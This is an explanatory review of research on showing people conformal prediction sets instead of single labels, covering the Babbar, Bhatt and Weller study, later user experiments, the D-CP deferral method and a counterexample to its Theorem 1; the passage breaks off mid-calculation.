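# Babbar, Bhatt and Weller on prediction sets in human-AI teams

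## What is a prediction set, and why show one to a person?

A prediction set is a list of one or more labels that a classifier offers for a case. A classifier is a program that sorts cases, such as photographs or scans, into categories. When it advises a person, it usually offers only its top-1 prediction, the label to which it gives the highest probability. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked whether people decide better when they see a set with a stated error rate instead of that one label.

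In Babbar, Bhatt and Weller's first study, participants rated sets as more useful than single labels and trusted the model more, but they did not choose the right label more often. Because some sets are too long to help, the researchers proposed D-CP, a method that shows a set for some cases and leaves the person to decide the others without advice. In their second study, participants with D-CP answered more accurately than those who saw a set for every case, and they rated the advice as more useful.

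Babbar, Bhatt and Weller all worked at the University of Cambridge, and Bhatt and Weller also worked at the Alan Turing Institute. They presented the paper at IJCAI, a large general conference on AI. It is part of a larger project by Babbar, which Weller and Bhatt supervised. In the slides on that project, *Set Valued Predictions for Human-AI Teams*, Babbar put the question more bluntly: "Are prediction sets useful in Human-AI teams in the first place?"

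The usual argument for showing a person a prediction set comes from medicine. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) imagine a doctor whose patient most likely has a stomach ache, but who also has to rule out stomach cancer. A single label doesn't help with that. A list that reliably contains the true diagnosis does, because any diagnosis missing from it is unlikely. But a set doesn't show which of its members is most likely, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, so the person needs some way to choose among them.

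### Building a set

A modern classifier gives every label a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Babbar's slides describe a naive procedure for building a 90% set, which treats these numbers as probabilities and adds labels, starting with the highest number, until the total reaches 0.9. The set is not guaranteed to contain the true label 90% of the time, because the numbers need not match how often the classifier is right. Angelopoulos and colleagues built naive sets with nine standard classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Even after a standard correction to the probabilities, the sets contained the true label for 88.5% to 89.6% of images.

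Conformal prediction (CP) replaces the fixed total with a threshold learned from data. Babbar and colleagues use the split version, the most common one, which has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on one part of the data.
2. Take a calibration set, meaning labelled cases kept out of training, and compute a conformity score for the true label of each case. The score is a number for how well a label fits a case according to the model. In the simplest version it is just the probability that the classifier gives to the label.
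3. Choose an error rate α, the share of cases in which the set may miss the true label, and take the α quantile of the calibration scores as the threshold. With α = 0.1, about a tenth of the true labels score below it.
4. For a new case, score every possible label and put into the set each one at or above the threshold.

Step 3 needs a small correction when there are few calibration cases. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) count n + 1 cases instead of n, to include the new one. When higher scores mean a better fit, they rank the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)α, rounded down.

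Suppose there are nine calibration images, and the classifier gives their true labels the probabilities 0.15, 0.35, 0.42, 0.55, 0.61, 0.70, 0.82, 0.90 and 0.97. With α = 0.1 the position is 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the threshold is the lowest score, 0.15. With α = 0.2 it is the second lowest, 0.35. Here is what three new images get, in a task with four labels:

| Probabilities for the new image | Set at α = 0.1 (threshold 0.15) | Set at α = 0.2 (threshold 0.35) |
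| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.93 for one label, 0.07 shared by the rest | one label | one label |
| 0.50, 0.38, 0.08, 0.04 | two labels | two labels |
| 0.30, 0.28, 0.22, 0.20 | all four labels | no label |

At α = 0.1, harder images get larger sets, as the designers of these methods intend. The empty set in the last column is valid, because a method allowed to miss the true label a fifth of the time can miss it on images where every label scores badly. Nine images are too few for α = 0.05, because the position (10 × 0.05, rounded down) is zero, so no threshold is low enough and every label goes into every set.

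### What the guarantee covers

Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label. Writing Γ(X) for the set that the method builds for a new case X with true label Y, the guarantee is

$$P\big(Y \in \Gamma(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The coverage guarantee assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning they could come in any order without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Hullman and colleagues explain the guarantee using ranks, and their argument can be applied to the nine images. Adding the score of the new image's true label to the nine scores makes ten. If the ten cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks. The set misses the true label only when the new score is below 0.15, which means it is the lowest of the ten. The chance of that is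 one in ten, so coverage is 90%.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that the guarantee holds even when the model fits the data very badly or the sample is small. A bad model produces larger sets, however. ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of test photographs for the same classes, is harder for existing classifiers, and ResNet-152's accuracy drops from 78% to 67%. When Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues recalibrated on the new photographs, coverage stayed at 90%, but the average set from their method grew from 2.11 labels to 5.69. If they had kept the old threshold, the guarantee would no longer have applied, because the old and new photographs are not exchangeable. For the same reason, a hospital that buys a new scanner would need to recalibrate on the new scans to keep the guarantee.

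The 90% is an average in two ways. One is that it averages over calibration sets, so coverage with any single calibration set can be lower. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the distribution of the coverage a user gets once the calibration set is fixed. For nine calibration cases and α = 0.1, it is a Beta(9, 1) distribution, which has a mean of 0.9 but about a 13% chance of coverage below 0.8. With a thousand calibration cases, coverage typically deviates from 90% by about one percentage point.

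The coverage guarantee also averages over new cases, and this matters more to a person reading a set. In the worked example, the set with all four labels always contains the true one, so other sets must have coverage below 90% to bring the average back down. The same happens with real classifiers. In one ImageNet test with a 90% target, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues found that sets of more than 100 labels contained the true one 97% of the time, while sets with at most one label did so 88% of the time. Ideally, coverage would be 90% for each individual case, but Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) note in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* that no method can achieve this without strong assumptions about the data.

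People still misread the guarantee. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that present conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. They compare this to the familiar mistake of reading a 95% confidence interval as a 95% chance that this particular interval contains the true value. The survey questions that Babbar and colleagues used encourage the same misreading. They began "The classifier is 90% sure that the true answer is in", followed by the set for that image.

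### Three scores, and why sets get long

Any conformity score gives the same guarantee, so the choice of score mainly affects how large the sets are and which cases get the large ones. Babbar and colleagues use three scores.

The worked example uses LAC (least ambiguous classifiers), which scores each label by its probability. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, proved that thresholding the probabilities gives the smallest sets on average if the probabilities are correct. They also noted that the method can produce empty sets.

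APS (adaptive prediction sets) adds labels in order, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passes a threshold. This is the naive procedure, except that calibration sets the threshold. If the threshold is 0.93, the image with probabilities 0.50, 0.38, 0.08 and 0.04 gets three labels, compared with two under LAC. Romano and colleagues designed APS because a single cut-off on probability, as in LAC, treats easy and hard cases unevenly.

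RAPS (regularised adaptive prediction sets) is APS with a penalty on labels far down the list. The user picks a rank, say five, and a penalty λ. Each label past that rank adds an extra λ to the running total, so the penalty is λ for the sixth label and 2λ for the seventh. As a result, unlikely labels rarely enter the set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced RAPS, and Babbar and colleagues used it to build the sets they showed to people.

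RAPS adds the penalty because APS sets can become very long when there are many labels. With 1,000 classes, hundreds of them get a tiny probability, and their order is mostly noise. If the true label is among these for even one calibration image in twenty, APS has to include many of them to reach 95% coverage, and it does so for other images too. With ResNet-152 on ImageNet at 90% coverage, the average APS set had 10.4 labels and the average RAPS set 2.11. But a strong penalty limits every set to a few labels, so coverage falls below 90% for the hardest images and rises above it for the easy ones, which keeps the average at 90%.

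Babbar and colleagues had the same problem with CIFAR-100, the dataset they used for both user studies. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes it as 100 classes of 600 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels. Many classes are similar. Five are kinds of tree (maple, oak, palm, pine and willow), and otters, beavers and seals are separate classes, so at that resolution it is often reasonable for a classifier to spread its probability over several labels. With a standard network that was about 65% accurate, APS produced sets of more than 15 labels for 20% of the images.

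That figure probably comes from a stricter error rate than the 0.1 used in the user studies. Babbar and colleagues don't state the rate, but elsewhere in the paper they report an average APS set of 4.61 labels at α = 0.1. If a fifth of the sets had at least 16 labels, those alone would contribute at least 3.2 to the average, and the rest could average no more than about 1.8 labels. That is possible, but it would be an odd distribution. Some of their other experiments use α = 0.05, which would normally produce longer sets. Whichever rate they used, a list of sixteen candidates is little help to a person who has to name what is in a blurry thumbnail.

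### Leaving cases to a person

A prediction set that contains every label gives a person no advice. Sadinle and colleagues observe that a classifier that gives no answer is equivalent to one that returns the full list of labels. So when the set would be long, one might as well leave those cases to the person, and there is a separate literature on when to do so.

The older approach in that literature, rejection learning, has the model decline to answer whenever its confidence is too low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that this ignores whoever has to decide next. Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and does badly on the rare kind without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at those cases, the team does better when the model answers them, despite its low confidence. Where the doctor is strong, the model should pass on more cases than its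 confidence alone would suggest. Their alternative, which they named learning to defer, trains the model to leave some cases to a person and takes that person's strengths and weaknesses into account during training.

Babbar and colleagues build on the method in Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). It trains a classifier together with a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert answers, using examples that include the expert's past decisions. The ideal rejector defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best label. Training the two together matters when the model is too simple to do well on every case, because the classifier can then be less accurate on the cases the expert handles and use its capacity for the rest. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) is a more recent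 paper on deferral.

Babbar and colleagues saw a gap in research on both conformal prediction and deferral. Statisticians had judged conformal methods by their coverage and the size of their sets, and none of the earlier conformal papers the paper cites had shown anyone a set. Deferral researchers had considered the person from the start, but their models gave a single label whenever they didn't defer. D-CP combines deferral with conformal prediction sets.

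The first gap was a little narrower than this suggests. Straitouri and colleagues, working at the same time, also proposed conformal sets as advice for experts, though they tested the idea only in simulation. Their system requires the expert to choose from the set, whereas participants in the studies by Babbar and colleagues could answer outside it. Babbar and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Levy and colleagues on labelling clinical notes, which had already suggested that recommending several options may be better for overall accuracy than recommending one.

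## Do people decide better with a set than with a single label?

Babbar and colleagues tested this with 30 people from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Two groups of 15 labelled the same 18 CIFAR-100 photographs. One group saw the classifier's top-1 prediction next to each photograph, and the other saw a RAPS set (which penalises unlikely labels) built with α = 0.1. The researchers paid £10 an hour and rejected anyone who mislabelled one of three easy warm-up images.

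To see whether difficulty matters, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller ranked the test photographs by entropy, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many labels. They divided the ranking into three equal bands and took six photographs from each, including two they chose because the top-1 prediction was wrong but the set contained the true label. For one of these, a photograph of a pear, the single-label group read that the classifier's top prediction was "orange", and the set group read that it was 90% sure the answer was orange or pear.

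After each photograph, participants gave their own label, their confidence in it, and a rating of how useful the advice was (the reported utility). At the end they rated their trust in the model. All ratings ran from 1 to 10.

| Photographs | Measure | Top-1 | RAPS set | p value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.999 |
| All | Reported utility | 5.43 | 6.94 | 0.003 |
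| All | Confidence | 7.21 | 7.88 | 0.082 |
| All | Trust in the model | 5.87 | 8.00 | < 0.001 |
| Easiest third | Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.486 |
| Easiest third | Reported utility | 6.07 | 6.35 | 0.438 |
| Easiest third | Confidence | 7.88 | 8.82 | 0.013 |
| Hardest third | Accuracy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.828 |
| Hardest third | Reported utility | 5.30 | 7.28 | 0.001 |
| Hardest third | Confidence | 6.64 | 6.96 | 0.489 |

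The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both kinds of advice really had the same effect.

Accuracy was the same in both groups. Babbar and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the middle band, but it works out from their other figures to about 0.74 with single labels and 0.75 with sets, so there was no effect there either. Participants did rate sets as much more useful than single labels on hard photographs. They rated the two about equally useful on easy ones, presumably because easy photographs get short sets.

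On the easy photographs, people with sets were also more confident but no more accurate, which would be a worrying side effect if it were real. However, the confidence result isn't significant after a standard correction for the table's ten tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The utility and trust results are still significant.

In the abstract, Babbar and colleagues write that sets "improve human-AI team performance over showing the top-1 prediction alone". That claim rests on the ratings. In the body of the paper, they report no significant difference in team accuracy. In the slides, Babbar answers "Yes!" to the question of whether sets are better than single predictions, citing usefulness and trust. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) incorrectly credit the 2022 paper with showing that sets can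 improve accuracy over single labels.

### What 30 people and 18 photographs can show

The choice of photographs favoured the sets. The researchers report that every set contained the true label, while the top-1 prediction was right for only 12 of the 18 photographs. That error rate is realistic for a classifier with about 65% accuracy. But in a random sample of 100 photographs with 90% coverage, about ten sets would miss the true label, and the top-1 prediction would be wrong in nearly all of those cases too. The sets would therefore contain the true label for only about 25 of the roughly 35 photographs with wrong single labels. In the study they contained it for all such photographs, yet accuracy was equal with sets and with single labels.

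Participants shown a single label got 76% of answers right, compared with 67% for the classifier. To reach 90% accuracy on the easy photographs, they must have overruled at least 70% of the wrong labels. A set adds little when people can already see that the classifier is wrong. Participants shown a set always had the right answer in it, but they still chose a wrong one for about one photograph in four.

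The trust ratings have a similar problem. The sets always included the correct label and the single labels were wrong a third of the time, so anyone who recognised most of the photographs had good reason to trust the sets more. People with sets also read that the classifier was "90% sure", and people with single labels got no number. The higher ratings could come from the list of labels, the 90% figure or the sets' better record. Babbar's slides mention a comparison, not included in the paper, between RAPS sets and the top-1 prediction plus random labels. Babbar concluded from it that sets have to reflect the model's uncertainty accurately.

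Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, judged that Babbar, Bhatt and Weller's 15 people per group were too few to detect a difference in accuracy. With groups that small, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation. The error margins on Babbar, Bhatt and Weller's accuracy figures imply a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, so their study would have missed a real gain of five points about three times in four. Their data fit anything from a seven-point loss to a seven-point gain. They would have needed about 175 people per group to detect a three-point gain reliably.

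*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) raises another objection to the hand-picked photographs. Because the researchers selected them by looking at the model's output, they are not exchangeable with the calibration photographs, and the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to them. The objection is correct, although coverage here was higher than stated. Participants read that 90% of the sets would contain the true label, and all of them did. The study therefore can't show how people fare when a set misses the true label.

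The reported numbers of photographs and participants are also inconsistent, though this doesn't change the result. The paper gives 18 photographs, but Babbar and colleagues' poster gives 15, as do the captions in the paper's supplement (six with a wrong top-1 prediction and nine with a right one). The abstract gives n = 120, but the studies in the paper add up to 110 people: the 30 in this study, another 20 who labelled photographs without advice, and 60 in the later test of D-CP.

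### The larger experiments

Zhang and colleagues recruited 600 people on Prolific and preregistered their analysis plan. Each participant labelled 16 ImageNet photographs in one of four conditions: no advice, the top-1 prediction with the model's score for it, the ten most likely labels with their scores, or a RAPS set with α = 0.05. Participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct answer and could search the full list of classes if they disagreed with the advice.

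Four of the 16 photographs were ordinary. The researchers corrupted the other 12 with heavy blur, snow or frost to simulate data unlike the model's training data. They also balanced the photographs by difficulty for the model and by whether the prediction set was short or long for its group.

Overall, people without advice got 41% right, people with the top-1 prediction 63%, people with ten labels 64% and people with sets 66%. The three-point lead of sets over single labels depends heavily on the mix of photographs, though. Here are four of the groups:

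| Photographs | Average set size | Top-1 prediction right | People's accuracy with top-1 | People's accuracy with sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8.0 | 40% | 55.6% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, easy | about 17 | 100% | 89.6% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30.1 | 0% | 16.9% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 90.8 | 10% | 40.9% | 51.1% |

People did better with sets than with single labels where the top-1 prediction was mostly wrong, including on one group of ordinary photographs, the hard ones with shorter sets. Corruption alone did not make sets useful. On corrupted photographs that the model still got right, people with sets did ten points worse than people with single labels. On easy ordinary photographs, where the top-1 prediction was also always right, sets gave no advantage and tended to lower accuracy.

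Accuracy also varied with set length, at least for ordinary photographs. On the hard ones with longer sets, which averaged 51.5 labels, accuracy with sets fell 21 points to 52.8%. Length may not explain the whole drop, because these photographs may also be harder to recognise. On hard corrupted photographs, people did no worse with longer sets than with shorter ones.

Both formats look less useful when compared with no advice. On the hard corrupted photographs with shorter sets, people without advice got 23.6% right, which was better than with the top-1 prediction but much worse than with a set. Where the sets were longer, people without advice got 52.2% right. A set of about 91 labels did not improve on that, and the single label lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

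Jessica Hullman, whose lab ran the experiment, wrote in a blog post that sets offer little over single labels on ordinary photographs and slightly higher accuracy on corrupted ones. She also pointed out a limit of the design. On corrupted photographs, the accuracy of the top-1 prediction fell sharply, but the sets grew so much that they kept most of their coverage (above 80% across the whole collection). The results therefore apply best where sets stay more reliable than single labels under unexpected conditions, and she wasn't sure that anyone could know this in advance.

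Zhang and colleagues didn't find the large difference in perceived usefulness that Babbar and colleagues had found. They asked participants how much of their possible earnings they would pay to have the same advice in another round. The average was $1.70 for the top-1 prediction and $1.78 for sets, a difference well within the margin of error. The measure is noisy, and some of the sets were very large. But the single label came with a score this time, so the result fits the suspicion that part of the earlier gap in ratings came from the "90% sure" statement shown with the sets.

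Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 450 people, also on a plan registered in advance. They used three tasks:

- naming a common object from 20 options after seeing its photograph for 0.22 seconds,
- choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment from ten options,
- classifying a name in a Wikipedia sentence, again from ten options.

For each task, 50 people had no advice, 50 saw the three most likely labels, and 50 saw a RAPS set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list and drew the test cases at random, so their objection to the earlier study doesn't apply here. Participants didn't see the model's ranking or scores.

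People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three labels in all three tasks, by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations. They were more accurate than people given no advice by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. The sets had no consistent effect on speed.

Nobody in this experiment saw only the top-1 prediction. The conformal sets averaged between 1.68 and 2.49 labels, and they helped most when they contained exactly one. A participant shown a one-label set was effectively seeing a top-1 prediction, with the added information that the model was confident enough to exclude every other label. So a good part of the sets' advantage over three labels comes from showing a single label when the model is confident. The trial is good evidence that a list should vary in length, but it can't show whether a list works better than a single label.

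A follow-up on the emotion task supports the same conclusion. With the same model and a less efficient version of RAPS, the average set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, and people's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about equally well on sets of the same length in both versions, but the less efficient version produced fewer sets with a single label. The model alone got 67.2% right on this task, more than people did with any of the advice.

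Both of these experiments used members of the public. Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, compared single and set-valued advice with 62 cardiologists reading electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity). Cardiologists with set-valued advice made more accurate diagnoses. The advantage was clearest in complex cases (0.53 standard deviations) and among those with less than ten years of experience (0.67). Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the usual argument for sets, which uses a doctor as its example. But it was a Wizard-of-Oz study, meaning that the advice only appeared to come from a working system. It therefore tests the format rather than a real model, whose sets could be longer or miss the diagnosis more often.

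### How all of these can be true

Showing a person a set instead of a single label can help when the top-1 prediction is wrong, because the person may find the true label elsewhere in the set, but it can hurt when the top-1 prediction is right, because the person may pick one of the wrong labels instead. The overall result depends on how often the top-1 prediction is wrong, how large the sets are, and how well the person can tell the labels apart.

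In the study by Babbar and colleagues, sets could have tied with single labels even if they had a real effect, by helping when the top-1 prediction was wrong and hurting when it was right. Suppose sets raised accuracy by 20 points on the six photographs where the top-1 prediction was wrong. A loss of ten points on the other twelve would cancel the gain. Babbar and colleagues report accuracy by difficulty but not by whether the top-1 prediction was right, so we can't tell whether this happened or sets had no effect. The second split would have been more informative.

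Zhang and colleagues provide something close to that split. With sets, people did ten points worse when the top-1 prediction was always right, and 19 to 28 points better in the groups with shorter sets where it was mostly or always wrong. The classifier was right on 82.5% of ordinary photographs, which leaves few where a set could help. I expect the same is true of most well-trained classifiers on familiar data.

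In the same experiment, 60% of participants with a single label reported using the map of all the classes to look for a better match, compared with 28% or fewer of those with a list. On ordinary photographs, 90% of the people with sets took all their answers from the set. A list seems to discourage people from looking beyond it, which is fine as long as it contains the true label and they can recognise it.

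Cardiologists are presumably better at recognising the right answer on a short list than members of the public are with a thousand ImageNet classes, some of which they may never have heard of. A single diagnosis is also most likely to be wrong in complex cases. Both factors would make sets more useful in the study by Folgado and colleagues, but less experienced cardiologists benefited more, which suggests that skill at choosing doesn't fully explain the benefit. Those doctors may also have had more to gain from a diagnosis they hadn't thought of. Hullman and colleagues argue more generally that the link between a coverage guarantee and a decision maker's goal is unclear, so a 90% guarantee doesn't predict how much a set will help.

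In a 2026 user study by Noorani and colleagues, people tended to follow the AI's set. The study had 50 people count shapes in a picture they saw only briefly. Each person guessed a range of three numbers, saw a set from an AI model, and guessed again. People whose first range contained the right number dropped it 5.1% of the time when the AI's set included it and 35.3% of the time when it didn't. With a different version of the system, people whose first range missed the right number added it 35.8% of the time when the AI's set included it and 6.4% of the time when it didn't. Some of these gaps may reflect harder pictures, since the AI's errors were not assigned at random. The study also doesn't compare sets with single labels, because nobody saw a single label.

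The other study is less encouraging about lists for doctors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments with advice from a language model in different formats. According to a trade-press report, *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow incorrect suggestions, and step-by-step reasoning gave the best results. The lists were not conformal sets and had no stated error rate, so this finding doesn't contradict the result with cardiologists. But it makes it harder to assume that doctors benefit from a list just because they are used to thinking in lists.

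## How does D-CP decide when to show a set, and does its proof hold?

D-CP decides whether to defer before it builds a prediction set. Its classifier has a "defer" output in addition to the ordinary labels. If "defer" gets the highest probability for an image, the person answers alone; otherwise, the person sees a prediction set.

The classifier learns when to defer from training images that come with a record of whether a person labelled them correctly. Babbar and colleagues train it with a modified version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, a number that training makes as small as possible. For an image x with true label y, the loss is

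$$L = -\log p_y(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)=y]\,\log p_\perp(x).$$

p_y(x) is the probability the classifier gives to the true label, p_⊥(x) is the probability it gives to "defer", and h(x) is the person's answer. The bracketed indicator is 1 if the person is right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards a high probability on the true label. The second rewards deferring, but only on images the person labels correctly. The two terms compete on those images because all the outputs add up to 1.

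The weight β, between 0 and 1, controls how often the classifier defers. Mozannar and Sontag used a weight on the first term instead, but Babbar found that β gave finer control. (Babbar's thesis prints the first term without its logarithm, presumably by mistake, since the text describes β as the only change.)

A perfectly trained classifier multiplies the person's chance of being right by β and defers if the result is higher than its own chance of being right. Mozannar and Sontag's ideal rule makes the same comparison without β. If a person is right 90% of the time, a classifier with β = 1 defers whenever the probability of its best label is below 90%. With β = 0.8, it defers only below 72%, so it doesn't defer on some images that the person would have been more likely to get right.

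This rule compares the person alone with the model alone, but the choice in D-CP is between the person alone and the person with a set, since the person always gives the final answer. Suppose the person alone would be right 70% of the time and the model 60%. With β = 1, the person gets no set, even if a set of two labels would raise their accuracy to 90%. In a thesis, Babbar acknowledges that the policy doesn't learn about the model's uncertainty in any detail, and suggests training for deferral and set size together.

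### From the defer output to a set

Once the classifier is trained, D-CP has four more steps:

1. Run the classifier on the calibration set and drop every case that it defers.
2. For the remaining cases, divide each label's probability by 1 − p_⊥(x), so that the labels add up to 1 again.
3. Set the threshold from these cases, as in ordinary conformal prediction.
4. For a new case, defer if "defer" has the highest probability. Otherwise rescale the probabilities and build the set with this threshold.

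Suppose the classifier gives four labels 0.42, 0.21, 0.05 and 0.02, and gives "defer" 0.30. It doesn't defer the image, because 0.42 is the highest number. Dividing the four label values by their sum, 0.7, gives 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03. LAC scores each label by its probability, so with a threshold of 0.25 the person sees the first two labels. In the ideal case, this rescaling recovers the true label probabilities exactly, because "defer" reduces each of them by the same fraction.

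The coverage guarantee now has a condition in it:

$$P\big(Y \in \Gamma(X) \mid X \text{ is not deferred}\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The proof holds because the same fixed policy filters the calibration cases and the new ones, so the remaining cases are still exchangeable. If the calibration cases weren't filtered, the threshold would come from a mixture of easy and hard cases but apply only to the ones the classifier keeps. The guarantee doesn't apply to deferred cases, which have no set. With α = 0.1 and a 20% deferral rate, on average at least 72 of every 100 cases come with a set that contains the true label, and the person decides the 20 deferred cases without one.

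Dropping cases also leaves less data for calibration. A 20% deferral rate leaves 800 of 1,000 calibration images, and coverage then varies about 12% more from one calibration set to the next. Ending up with 1,000 usable images requires 1,250 labelled ones, or 25% more.

### Why the threshold might rise

Babbar and colleagues illustrate the idea with artificial data. They draw points from four overlapping Gaussian clouds centred on the corners of a square, and train a small neural network on 1,000 of them to predict which cloud a point came from. They then calibrate LAC with α = 0.05. Points near the borders between clouds get larger sets.

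Next they defer the 15% of points whose true label has the lowest score, and recalibrate on the rest without changing the network. The threshold rises from the 5th percentile of all the scores to the 5th percentile of the remaining 85%, which is about the 19th percentile of the original scores. Fewer labels meet it. One test point's set shrinks from three labels to one, and coverage on the kept points is still 95%.

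As Babbar and colleagues say, this policy isn't practical, because it needs the true labels of the test points, and it ignores what the person is good at. It also guarantees the result, because it defers the lowest-scoring 5% of points, which are the ones the old sets missed. The threshold can then be raised until 5% of the kept points are missed again. A policy that doesn't know the true labels may keep many of the points that the old sets missed.

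### The gap in Theorem 1

Theorem 1 is supposed to extend the result to realistic policies. It assumes that the classifier's average loss is lower on kept cases than on all cases, and concludes that the sets for kept cases contain fewer wrong labels on average. The proof first turns the lower loss into a higher average probability for the true label. The next step is that the α quantile of these probabilities must also be higher, so the threshold rises. But that step is invalid, because the average can rise while the α quantile falls.

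Here is a counterexample with ten calibration images, LAC and α = 0.2:

| Images | Probability of the true label | Largest probability of a wrong label | What the policy does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | keeps it |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 or less | defers them |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 or less | keeps them |

Before deferral, the threshold is the second-lowest score (11 × 0.2 rounds down to 2), which is 0.6. Only the first image has a wrong label in its set, so the average is 0.1 wrong labels per set. Deferring the six middling images raises the average probability of the true label from 0.665 to 0.7625, so the theorem's assumption holds. But with four images left, the threshold becomes the lowest score (5 × 0.2 = 1), which is 0.2. There is still one wrong label but only four sets, so the average number of wrong labels per set rises to 0.25.

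The assumption also holds for the usual logarithmic loss, which falls from 0.483 to 0.441. It fails for the share of wrong top-1 predictions, which rises from one in ten to one in four, but the proof doesn't use that measure.

A lower threshold can also add new wrong labels to the sets. Suppose the model had assigned 0.75 to the true label and 0.25 to a single wrong one for each of the last three images. The average probability would still rise, though only from 0.605 to 0.6125, and the threshold would still fall from 0.6 to 0.2. Every kept image would have a wrong label in its set.

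The example also works with an ordinary deferral policy. If a person has a 70% chance of being right on every image, a rule that defers when the model's highest probability is below 0.7 defers exactly the six images at 0.6. It keeps the first image because the model is confident, although wrong.

Two extra conditions repair the theorem. Write τ for the old threshold, τ′ for the new one, and W(t) for the number of wrong labels in a set built with threshold t. The theorem needs

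$$E_{\text{kept}}[W(\tau')] \;\le\; E_{\text{kept}}[W(\tau)] \;\le\; E_{\text{all}}[W(\tau)].$$

The left-hand inequality holds if the α quantile doesn't fall, since a higher threshold can only remove labels. The right-hand inequality means that, at the old threshold, kept cases have no more wrong labels on average than all cases. The proof establishes neither condition, and both fail in the counterexample.

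The quantile condition means that the old sets must already cover the kept cases at the promised rate. So the policy must defer at least as large a share of the cases the old sets missed as it does of all cases. Anyone with a labelled sample can check both conditions before using D-CP.

In the slides on the larger project, Babbar restates the theorem with a loss on the sets instead of on the classifier. This helps only partly, because the assumption then either keeps the threshold from falling or limits the wrong labels, but not both. It does the first if the loss is the rate at which the old sets miss the true label, and the second if the loss counts wrong labels.

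Even a repaired proof would not cover the version of D-CP that Babbar and colleagues tested on people. They note that the theorem strictly applies to scores that rise with the model's probability, such as LAC, and rely on experiments for APS and RAPS.

### What the simulations measured

In those experiments the sets did get smaller. Babbar and colleagues used CIFAR-100 with a simulated person who is right 70% of the time, a figure they chose because 20 participants without advice had averaged 69%. They also used CIFAR-10H, which adds about 50 people's labels to each test photograph in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset. For each of these photographs, they drew the simulated person's answer at random from the recorded labels. Because CIFAR-10H has no human labels for the training photographs, they trained another classifier to predict when the person would be right.

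These are the results with α = 0.1, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | Deferral rate | RAPS set size | APS set size | LAC set size | Classifier accuracy on kept images | Team accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 3.75 | 4.61 | 3.26 | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 2.36 | 2.93 | 2.07 | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10H | 0 | 1.91 | 2.83 | 2.47 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
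| CIFAR-10H | 20% | 1.49 | 2.13 | 1.51 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

Average set size fell with all three conformal methods, but part of the drop comes from removing hard images. The average at a deferral rate of zero includes every image, while the average at 20% includes only the kept ones. Removing the deferred images could produce the reported RAPS averages without any change to the kept images' sets, if the deferred images' sets had averaged 9.3 labels on CIFAR-100 and 3.6 on CIFAR-10H. Both sizes are plausible for hard images. The deferral loss also produces a different classifier, which may change the sets too. To isolate the effect of the new threshold, Babbar and colleagues would have had to compare sets for the same images from the same classifier before and after recalibration.

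"Team accuracy" suggests a person reading the sets, but the numbers don't fit that. With no deferral, it equals the classifier's own accuracy to two decimal places on both datasets. With 20% deferral on CIFAR-100, the classifier's top-1 prediction is right on 72.98% of the kept images and the simulated person is right on about 70% of the rest. That gives

$$0.8 \times 72.98 + 0.2 \times 70 \approx 72.4,$$

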